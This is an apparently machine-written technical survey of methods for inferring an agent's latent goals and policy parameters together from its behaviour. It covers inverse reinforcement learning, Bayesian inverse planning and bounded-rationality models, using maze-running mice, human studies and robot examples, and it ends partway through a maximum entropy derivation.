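# Inferring an agent's hidden goals and policy parameters together from its behaviour

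## What has to be inferred, and from what

Inferring an agent's goals and policy together means working out, from a record of what the agent did, both what it was trying to achieve and how it chose actions to achieve it. Roboticists do this to guess where a pedestrian or a drone is heading, neuroscientists to describe what drives an animal's movements, and machine-learning researchers to train programs on demonstrations. The agent's latent goal is the aim that governs its actions at a given time, called "latent" because the observer never sees it. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the policy parameters are the unknown numbers that determine this rule. Researchers judge a method mainly by how closely the recovered policy matches the true one and how often the method correctly identifies the agent's goal at a given time.

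A mouse in a maze is a good running example. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a home cage to a dark labyrinth with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. Each mouse could come and go for seven hours while an infrared camera filmed it from below. Without any training, the thirsty mice could find the port efficiently after about ten rewards, and later in the night they often ran straight there and straight back. The port gave a single drop and then shut off for 90 seconds, during which the mice generally explored elsewhere or went home. For most of their analysis, the team reduced the video to an ordered list of the junctions and dead ends each mouse passed. The same mouse at the same junction therefore turns towards the water on one trip and away from it on another,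 and the list doesn't record which kind of trip it is on.

### From a reward to a policy

Most methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out the parts of an MDP, which the maze can illustrate. A state $s$ is the node where the mouse stands, and an action $a$ is the corridor it takes next. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ measures how much the agent values taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a drop of water six steps away counts for $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, of a drop now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

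A reward function alone does not predict behaviour. For that the observer needs an account of how the agent plans, and a common one is the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The value of a next state is the log-sum-exp term, which behaves like a softened maximum over the actions available there. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the ordinary maximum is 1 and the softened one is about 1.31. If both are worth 1, the softened maximum rises to about 1.69, so a good alternative raises the state's value. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this term arises because the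 model agent collects reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus lets the model treat a suboptimal action as a random mistake, whereas a model of a perfect agent would give it zero probability.

The values then become action probabilities through the Boltzmann policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent chooses actions with higher values. At $\beta = 0$ it picks uniformly at random. With two actions worth 1 and 0, it takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. (The Bellman equation above is for $\beta = 1$; for other positive $\beta$, the softened maximum becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp \beta Q(s',a')$.) Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ does not change the policy, so many authors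 fix $\beta$ at 1 and let the size of the rewards determine how consistent the agent is.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) keep the Boltzmann policy but use an ordinary maximum in the recursion instead of the softened one. Their model agent may choose a suboptimal action at any step, but it plans as though all its later choices will be optimal. The two recursions give nearly the same results where one action is clearly best, but differ where several are about equally good.

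### Why neither unknown comes first

Now let the goal vary. Write $z_t$ for the latent goal at step $t$ and $\theta$ for all the policy parameters, including any that govern how goals change. Each goal has its own policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)$. If the next goal depends only on the current one, the joint model of everything, seen and unseen, is

$$p(s_{1:T+1}, a_{1:T}, z_{1:T}, \theta) = p(\theta)\,p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},\theta)\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

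where at the first step the goal term is just the starting distribution over goals. Read from left to right: the agent has some fixed parameters and a starting state; at each step it keeps or changes its goal, acts on it, and the environment responds. The environment's terms contain neither $z$ nor $\theta$, so they cancel when the observer conditions on what happened. What remains is the posterior $p(z_{1:T},\theta\mid s_{1:T+1},a_{1:T})$, the probability of each combination of goals and parameters given the record.

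It would be convenient to find the goals first and the parameters afterwards, or the other way round. Take a junction where left leads to water and right leads home, and suppose the mouse turns left. Sheng and colleagues compute the probability that goal $k$ was active at that step, its responsibility, as

$$p(z_t = k\mid \text{record}) = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

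where $f_k$ is the weight on goal $k$ that comes from context, supplied in their model by a small recurrent neural network. Put equal weights on water and home. If mice after water turn left here 90% of the time and mice going home do so 20% of the time, the left turn makes water 82% probable. If the true figures are 60% and 50%, the same turn makes it 55% probable. The goal posterior is only as good as the policies that go into it.

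The same dependence appears when the observer judges a whole path at once. For a maximum entropy policy, *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives the posterior over goals as

$$p(g\mid\tau) \propto p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

for a path $\tau$. The constant $Z_g$ adds up the exponentiated reward of every path the agent could have taken under goal $g$. Without it, a goal that pays well everywhere would win whatever the agent did. But getting it means working out what an agent with that goal would tend to do, which is the planning problem again. The paper treats the constant as too hard to estimate and trains an approximate posterior in its place.

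Starting from the policy raises the reverse problem, because the policy is hard to learn without knowing the goals. Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, study teams whose members each have a hidden goal. If the goal is labelled at every step, the observer can learn the policy almost entirely by counting how often the person took each action for each state and goal, adding a small prior count, and normalising. Without labels, the observer doesn't know which count an action belongs to. Suppose a mouse turns left at our junction six times in ten. It might be after water 60% of the time and never err. It might be after water half the time, turning left on 90% of the water trips and 30% of the trips home. Or it might have a single goal and a loose habit of turning left. Turn frequencies at one junction fit all three explanations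 equally well. To tell them apart, the observer needs structure across steps: goals that last for a while, and a reward that ties the choice at one junction to the choice at the next.

Methods therefore estimate the two together, usually by alternating between them. Zhu and colleagues, like Sheng and colleagues, use expectation-maximization (EM), which computes the responsibilities under the current policies, refits each policy with every step weighted by its responsibility, and repeats. Seo and Unhelkar also alternate, but they update approximate probability distributions over targets and over policies. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) has a smaller $\theta$, just the inverse temperature, so it can update a joint posterior over $\theta$ and the goal at every new observation.

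### How the goal behaves over time

The term $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},\theta)$ hides a substantive choice, because it is where the modeller decides what sort of thing a goal is.

The simplest assumption is that the goal stays fixed for a whole trajectory, so evidence accumulates. After five left turns at junctions like the one above (90% against 20%), the odds in favour of water are about 1,800 to 1, and a single right turn only lowers them to about 230 to 1. This assumption suits a short, purposeful trip, and much early work on multiple goals relied on it. The methods that Zhu and colleagues review sort whole episodes into groups and then fit one reward to each.

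If the goal can switch, older actions are weaker evidence of the current goal. If the mouse in the example has a 10% chance of swapping goals at each step, five left turns now put the probability of water at 97%, and one right turn lowers it to 47%. The observer reacts faster to a change of goal but is also more easily misled by a stray turn. The balance between the two depends on the switching rate, which is itself part of $\theta$. In the basic version, used by Zhu and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, the goals follow a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. Seo and Unhelkar let it also depend on the state of the task and the action. Even that may leave out relevant history, such as whether the mouse has just drunk or has just run into its fifth dead end. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) include the recent past in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with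 Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, and Sheng and colleagues use a recurrent network to do so without a preset window.

A drifting goal is a different sort of object. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, treat the reward at each moment as a blend of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a value to every place:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_k(t)\,u_k(s)$$

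The maps $u_k$ are fixed, while the weights $w_k(t)$ change smoothly over time, as thirst or fatigue might. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) fits a drifting model to the maze data and finds that the weight on water rises and then falls, while the weight on home rises later. Such a model has no moment at which the mouse switches from wanting water to wanting to go home, so recovering the goal means estimating each weight over time, and the share of correctly labelled steps is no longer an obvious score.

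### Rewards, or the action probabilities themselves

The other choice is whether $\theta$ holds a reward function for each goal, from which the policy is computed by solving the Bellman equation, or the action probabilities themselves.

The main reason to infer rewards is that they can remain useful when the environment changes. A new shortcut through a wall of the maze makes a table of turn probabilities out of date at every junction where the best route changes. With the reward still at the water port, solving the Bellman equation for the new layout gives a sensible route. Arora and Doshi trace this argument to Stuart Russell, and add that even slightly noisier transitions can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward intact. However, an inferred reward may not transfer, because many rewards fit the same record. Gleave and Toyer point out that some of these rewards imply different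 actions in states the demonstrator never visited, and those states often come up in a new environment.

Whether a reward is also more compact than a policy depends on the reward. In the labyrinth, a table of turns needs 126 free numbers per goal, two at each of the 63 three-way junctions and none at the dead ends, where the mouse can only turn back. A reward with a separate value for each of the 127 nodes needs 127. A reward needs fewer numbers than the table when the modeller can say in advance that a goal is a place, because the place and its value, together with $\beta$ and $\gamma$, then determine the probability of every turn.

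Modelling action probabilities directly does not require assuming that the agent plans. In Seo and Unhelkar's running example, two teammates, Alice and Rob, must carry boxes that neither can lift alone. If they head for different boxes, the team's behaviour is not optimal for their shared task, and a method that infers a single reward from it starts from a false assumption. A table of each person's action probabilities, given their target, can still describe this behaviour. Rosenberg and colleagues found that local turning rules largely account for how the mice explore, with no need for a memory of the places they have visited. An IRL method will return a reward for this exploration too, but it may not correspond to anything the mice want.

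These are two special cases of a more general framework. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) define a "planner" as any mapping from a situation and some parameters to behaviour. The parameters can include utilities, a discount factor, mistaken beliefs about the environment or a bare decision rule, and the modeller chooses which to fix and which to learn. They also stress that the modeller must fix something, since nothing useful can be inferred from behaviour without assumptions about the planner or its parameters.

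### Origins and names

Recovering a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a policy. Russell (1998) introduced the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, partly with models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then derived two methods for an observer who knows the whole policy and a third for one who has only sampled trajectories. The set is always large (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so they proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives, which a linear program can do efficiently. Their agent makes no mistakes and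 has a single reward, with no latent goal in the sense used here.

*Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* (Verma and Rao, 2006) uses a graph of random variables in which the action depends on the state and on a goal variable. Verma and Rao tested the model on a 7×7 maze with three possible goals. The imitator first explores the maze, plans routes to goals it sets itself, and updates its policy for a goal whenever a plan succeeds. It then watches a teacher and computes the probability of each goal, using its own policy in place of the teacher's. This substitution works to the extent that the teacher navigates as the imitator does. When the teacher took a detour and stopped short, the imitator still inferred the likely destination and went there without the detour. The model includes both goals and policies, but the imitator does not estimate them jointly from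 the teacher's behaviour. In a follow-up, Verma and Rao (2007) used EM to learn dynamics and policies from the teacher's observed states.

The literature since then spans several fields and has no standard terminology. Work on animals usually uses "intention" for the latent goal, while *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025), a robotics paper, uses "intent".

| Work | Its name for the latent goal | What the policy parameters are |
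|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | intention | one reward function per intention, plus the switching rule |
| Seo and Unhelkar | mental state, mental model or latent state | the action probabilities, plus the switching rule |
| Yin and colleagues | intention or goal state | the inverse temperature, called the "intention parameter" |
| Ashwood and colleagues | time-varying weights on goal maps | the goal maps |
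| Verma and Rao | goal or intent | the action probabilities for each goal |

The symbols are more confusing than the terminology. Yin and colleagues write $\theta$ for the goal, which is $z in the joint model above, and $\alpha$ for the inverse temperature. Their "intention parameter" describes how closely the target keeps to the shortest path, whatever its goal. Sheng and colleagues use $\theta$ for the weights of the recurrent network alone and $\Theta$ for those weights together with the rewards.

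## Inferring a goal together with how well the agent plans

When an agent takes a roundabout route, an observer has to decide how much of the route to attribute to the agent's goal and how much to its planning. A mouse that wanders on its way to the water port may want to explore, or it may be lost. In Bayesian inverse planning, the observer can address both questions at once by modelling how the agent plans, leaving the goal and perhaps some features of the planner unknown, and inferring these unknowns from the agent's actions.

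### From candidate goals to a posterior

The observer first lists the goals the agent might have. For each goal, the observer solves the planning problem, which gives the probability of every action in every state. Next, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took. Bayes' rule then weights each product by the goal's prior probability and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the inverse temperature $\beta$ is also unknown, the list contains pairs of a goal and a value of $\beta$, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For a goal $g$ that doesn't change along the path,

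$$p(g,\beta\mid s_{1:T+1},a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; p(g)\,p(\beta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t,g)$$

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people interpret each other's actions in roughly this way, and tested the idea with animations. A dot, which the participants took to be an alien, moved through a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall. In the model, the agent receives a penalty equal to the length of each step until it reaches its goal, and it chooses its steps with a Boltzmann policy. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips. When each clip paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was.

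The planning step matters because the observer has to work out which route the alien would have taken to each goal, even if it didn't take that route. If the wall is solid, an alien that walks around it could be heading for either of the two goals on the far side. If the wall has a gap on the direct route to one of them, an alien that still walks around is probably not after that goal, and people's ratings for that goal fell.

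Baker and colleagues compared three kinds of goal: a single fixed one, one that could change after any action, and one with a possible subgoal along the way. They also tested a simple rule that uses only the latest move. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien's previous paths and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the cross-validated correlations with people's judgements.

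| Model | Goal during the path | Earlier goal, in retrospect | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move rule does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most clips have an obvious answer. It fails when the latest moves are ambiguous but the whole path is not. In some of those clips, people rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another because of a detour several steps earlier, while the rule's ratings for the two were about equal. No kind of goal fits best in all three experiments. But in each experiment, the model that best matched people also gave the aliens' paths the highest probability, so people may have been choosing a sensible notion of a goal for what they were shown.

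When the goal is fixed, the model can fit a detour only if the alien acts erratically, and the best-fitting $\beta$ in the first experiment was 0.5. When the goal could change, the best-fitting $\beta$ rose to 2.0 for the same paths. An estimate of how well an agent plans therefore depends on which goals the observer considers.

These correlations measure how closely the models agree with people, not whether they are right about an agent. Baker and colleagues also fitted $\beta$ to the participants' ratings, with one value for each model and experiment, rather than inferring it from each alien's path.

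### A corridor with two unknowns

Suppose an observer infers both $\beta$ and the goal from an agent's path. The agent is in a long corridor with a possible goal at each end, and each step has a reward of $-1$. A step towards the goal leaves the agent two steps nearer to it than a step away would, so its value is 2 higher. The Boltzmann policy therefore takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$, which is 0.88 for $\beta=1$ and 0.62 for $\beta=0.25$. The observer considers only these two values of $\beta$ and gives each value, and each goal, a prior probability of one half. The agent then goes right three times and left once.

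For the right-hand goal with $\beta=1$, the probability of those four steps is $0.88^3\times0.12$, or about 0.081. The same calculation gives their probability under each of the other three combinations. All four combinations have equal priors, so dividing each probability by the total gives the posterior.

| Goal | $\beta$ | Chance of a step right | Probability of the four steps | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
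| Right | 1 | 0.88 | 0.081 | 0.39 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.091 | 0.44 |
| Left | 1 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.033 | 0.16 |

Adding the two rows for each goal gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.83. An observer who had fixed $\beta$ at 1 would have put it at 0.98.

The gap arises because each step is stronger evidence about the goal when the agent is more consistent. A step to the right multiplies the odds for the right-hand goal by $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 7.4 for the more consistent agent ($\beta=1$) and 1.6 for the less consistent one ($\beta=0.25$). Three steps right and one left leave a net two steps right, so the odds are 55 to 1 for the first agent but only 2.7 to 1 for the second. The step to the left also lowers the observer's probability that $\beta=1$ from 0.70 to 0.40, which makes all the earlier steps weaker evidence about the goal.

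Assuming too much rationality therefore makes the observer overconfident. Suppose the agents have $\beta=0.25$ and half of them pursue each goal. Of those that take three steps right and one left, only 73% want the right-hand goal, but an observer who assumes $\beta=1$ is 98% sure that each one does. Assuming too little rationality leaves the observer unsure for longer than the evidence warrants. An observer with a prior over $\beta$ avoids committing to either error, provided that the prior includes values close to the true one.

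Using the whole posterior also matters. The most probable row in the corridor table has a probability of only 0.44, and acting on it alone ignores a one-in-six chance that the agent wants the other goal. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) reports a case in which a robot shares an intersection with another agent. When the robot planned with only a point estimate from its posterior, it sometimes committed to aggressive manoeuvres, and both agents entered the intersection and had to brake. Planning with the full posterior was safer and more efficient.

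### Agents that search a little, act and search again

A Boltzmann agent errs only through random slips, but people often fail because they didn't look far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build this kind of failure into the planner. Their model agent searches for a plan using a version of A*, a standard algorithm that favours states with a low estimated total cost. In their version, the search is somewhat random and stops after a limited number of states. The agent follows the resulting partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search limit is also random, and averages 38 states at the settings used for the main tests.

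This model can infer an agent's goal even from a failed attempt. In one of the test domains, an agent moves through a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, when it should have fetched two other keys first, and gets stuck. A recogniser that assumes every goal is achievable can't infer that the agent wants the blue gem, because the gem is now out of reach. With limited search, an agent that wants the gem is quite likely to make this mistake, because opening the nearest door looks like progress to a planner that stops early.

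The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses. Here, each guess is a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that no longer cover the current step, then increases the relative weight of guesses that predicted the observation. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it can resample the set, bring back discarded goals that now look close, or replan from the point where a guess went wrong. Because the model agent plans as it acts, the observer can do the same, and never needs a complete policy for every goal.

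Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, implemented here by computing a full Boltzmann policy for each goal with value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. They also ran an "oracle" version that was given the observed paths in advance and could concentrate its computation on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, given three quarters of a path.

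| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Bayesian IRL does no better than guessing in the gem maze and in the intrusion domain, where an attacker may target up to ten servers and there are around $10^{30}$ states. This is weak evidence about whether people are Boltzmann-rational, because value iteration didn't finish. The oracle mostly avoids this problem and is ahead of SIPS in the larger domains by this stage of the path. After a quarter of the path, SIPS leads the oracle in every domain except Intrusion Detection. The clearest advantage of SIPS is therefore computation time. In the gem maze it took under a second per step on average, against 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian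 IRL.

The comparison with people tests the planning model better, but it is small. Eight people judged ten paths, six of which were suboptimal or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with the oracle. In one path, the agent turns back for a second key. The Boltzmann model keeps giving the wrong gem the highest probability because, under that model, an agent is fairly likely to undo what it has just done through a random slip.

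The 2020 model SIPS infers the goal and the plan, but the observer has to supply the parameters that control how long the agent tends to search and how noisy the search is. In the main test, the suboptimal paths came from the same planner and parameters that SIPS assumed. When the team generated the gem-maze paths with a much less persistent planner, averaging 8 states per search, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Accuracy was 0.79 on paths from five people, whose planning method was unknown. SIPS is therefore usable when its parameters are somewhat wrong.

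### Inferring how much an agent computes

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate how much computation an agent uses along with its reward. They begin with a case that Boltzmann noise can't fit. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In a second maze, the orange star is the same number of steps away, but finding the route takes more search, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. A Boltzmann policy predicts the same behaviour in both mazes because the values of the two routes haven't changed.

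Their model gives agent $i$ a distribution over budgets $b$, with parameters $\eta_i$, and averages over it:

$$p(a\mid s) = \sum_b p(b\mid\eta_i)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,b)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s;R,b)$ is the policy of an agent with reward function $R$ that stops planning after $b$ units of computation. The method fits $R$ and $\eta_i$ together to maximize the probability of the observed actions. Rerunning a planner for every possible budget would be slow, so the method requires an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any moment with a usable answer. For example, a single search to depth 20 also gives the observer the policies for depths 1 to 19.

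The team first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount to the agent. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rough estimate of value beyond that. On new states, the latent-budget model predicted the next action 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with an inferred temperature and 16% for a search of fixed depth 20. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the temperatures inferred for the five agents did not differ significantly. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come from the values of the exits, so an observer can learn how far an agent looks ahead and still be wrong about what it wants. These results are a best case because the simulated agents followed exactly the model that the team fitted.

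The gains in prediction nearly vanish when the agents are people. In one game, a player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. When the team fitted budgets by player skill, the latent-budget model identified the intended colour from the description 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they fitted budgets by difficulty, it was slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a model that varied how the search explores and 42.1% for one without search.

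The inferred budgets are still informative. They rise with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, and in the colour game the weakest players look like purely literal speakers. But only the mazes test whether the method can recover budgets and hidden goals together. The chess data tests only the budgets, because every player wants to win and the team learned the value of positions beforehand.

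The two-star example also shows that an observer can learn more about the planner in some environments than in others. In an open corridor, an agent that looks one step ahead will behave like one that looks twenty steps ahead. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) therefore treats the choice of environment as a problem of experimental design, and picks the one where the observer should learn most about the agent's cognitive parameters from its behaviour. This helps an experimenter who can build mazes, but not someone who has only a recording. Even with a well-chosen environment, the observer has to assume a family of planners, because of a general impossibility result on separating planner from reward.

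### Learning an agent's habits from demonstrations

An agent may depart from the expected path out of habit, rather than because it slips or searches too shallowly. Suppose that a shop lies to the north-east of someone's home and their office to the south-east. Going north first or east first is equally quick on the way to the shop, but this person always goes north, through a park. If they set off east this morning, they are probably going to work. No value of $\beta$ can represent this habit, because a Boltzmann policy gives two equally good actions the same probability however rational the agent is.

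*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) does not use a planner. It requires a set of past demonstrations for each candidate goal. Because these are labelled with their goals, it can train one policy per goal by ordinary imitation learning. To recognise a goal from part of a new path, it compares the actions each policy would have taken with those the agent took. It then returns the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error, rather than a posterior probability for each goal.

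The team tried three imitation methods. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and AIRL is similar but also learns a reward. In a grid-world version of the park problem with two goals, all three recognised the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of the path. The baseline, which uses Q-learning to learn a policy for each goal from rewards, had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But the baseline wasn't trained on the demonstrations, so it couldn't learn the habit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such habits matter for recognition than that one learning algorithm is better than another.

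Results are more mixed when the agent has no such preference. The table gives F1 scores in the grid world. The "suboptimal" agents made needless turns on the spot, and the "optimal" ones took a shortest path.

| Behaviour | Goals | Share of path seen | Q-learning | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
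| Suboptimal | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 4 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Imitation helps most when the behaviour is suboptimal and there are many goals to tell apart. With optimal behaviour and two or four goals, Q-learning outperforms imitation at every share of the path tested, as expected, since it assumes optimal behaviour. It also outperforms cloning on optimal paths with six goals. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because each score averages ten tasks and the standard deviations for Q-learning and cloning at 10% of the path with two goals are around 0.3. In a second domain, a simulated robot arm with four targets, GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than that of a reward-trained baseline when the movements were noisy.

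Elhadad and colleagues added the biases and noise to the demonstrations artificially, so these tests don't show how well GRAIL would learn real people's habits. They also didn't test it under large changes to the environment, which can leave a learned policy out of date. GRAIL trains a separate policy for each goal, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of goals.

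### Goals missing from the list

All the methods so far choose among goals listed in advance. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those goals, even if the true one is missing. The planner parameters can then hide the mistake by making the agent look like a poor planner. If the agent in the corridor is guarding something in the middle, and paces four steps right and four steps left, an observer who lists only the two ends as goals gives each a probability of one half, and is 96% sure that $\beta$ is 0.25. Baker and colleagues needed a low $\beta$ for the same reason when they allowed only one fixed goal.

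*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that most goal-inference methods still use a fixed list of goals. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), for example, runs SIPS with one particle for each combination of goal and belief, which covers every listed possibility but no others. A very long list is a poor remedy because the observer has to simulate planning for each goal on it.

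Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use the agent's actions to propose possible goals. In their version of the Block Words task, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer knows only that it is an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, there are 145 to 807 possible words. After each move, the algorithm uses letter statistics to propose a few completions of the partial words on the table. It then simulates how an agent would have planned to spell each proposed word and weights the word by how well that plan explains all the moves so far, correcting for how likely the word was to be proposed. Finally, it resamples the old and new guesses down to a fixed number.

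The simulation is needed because a word can be a plausible completion of the letters but make no sense as a goal given the agent's actions. If the blocks spell "ink" and there is a spare "p", "pink" is a natural guess. If the agent then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" is still a good completion of "ink", but an agent trying to spell it would not cover the letter it needs next.

The team ran 16 such puzzles with 100 people and measured the overlap between people's guesses and each model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined method scored 0.35 with two guesses in memory. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without the planning check scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human sample overlapped at 0.44, so the model leaves a good part of people's guessing unexplained. Two guesses seem to fit best partly because people cling to early ideas. When the first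 moves misleadingly suggested a word, people were slow to drop it, and so was the model with two guesses. With more guesses, the model tended to avoid this mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and the planning budget to the whole group's answers, so the agent's skill at planning is a fixed setting here, as it was in Baker's experiments.

Letter statistics only work for words, so researchers have used language models to propose broader goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates 20 hypotheses about which food a colleague named Alice likes, and inverse planning reweights them as she acts. In this one scenario, the method gave the most probability to her true preferences, while the language model on its own did not. The robot method in the 2025 paper on actions and language also keeps an open-ended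 set of goals, and asks the person a question when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. An open-ended method still can't consider a goal that its proposal step never produces, but the person's answer can supply one that their actions didn't suggest.

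## Maximum entropy methods when the goal is hidden

In Baker and colleagues' model, the observer knows in advance that the cost of each step the alien takes is the step's length. A driver's costs are harder to guess because people weigh time against fuel, safety and stress, so an observer has to learn them from past trips. Maximum entropy IRL learns these costs and assigns a probability to every possible path. The observer can use those probabilities to infer a hidden goal.

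### From feature counts to a path distribution

Suppose the observer describes each path $\tau$ by a list of features $f(\tau)$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The reward for a path is $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Let $\tilde f$ be the average feature counts in the demonstrations. Because reward is linear in the counts, a model whose expected counts equal $\tilde f$ has the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

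Many models can match the totals observed in an agent's behaviour, and some of them are absurd. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and drives in circles on that trip.

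To rule out such models, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits least to any particular path. Formally, they maximize $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and $\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)=\tilde f$. Give the first constraint a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ and the second a vector of multipliers $\theta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

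$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \eta = 0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

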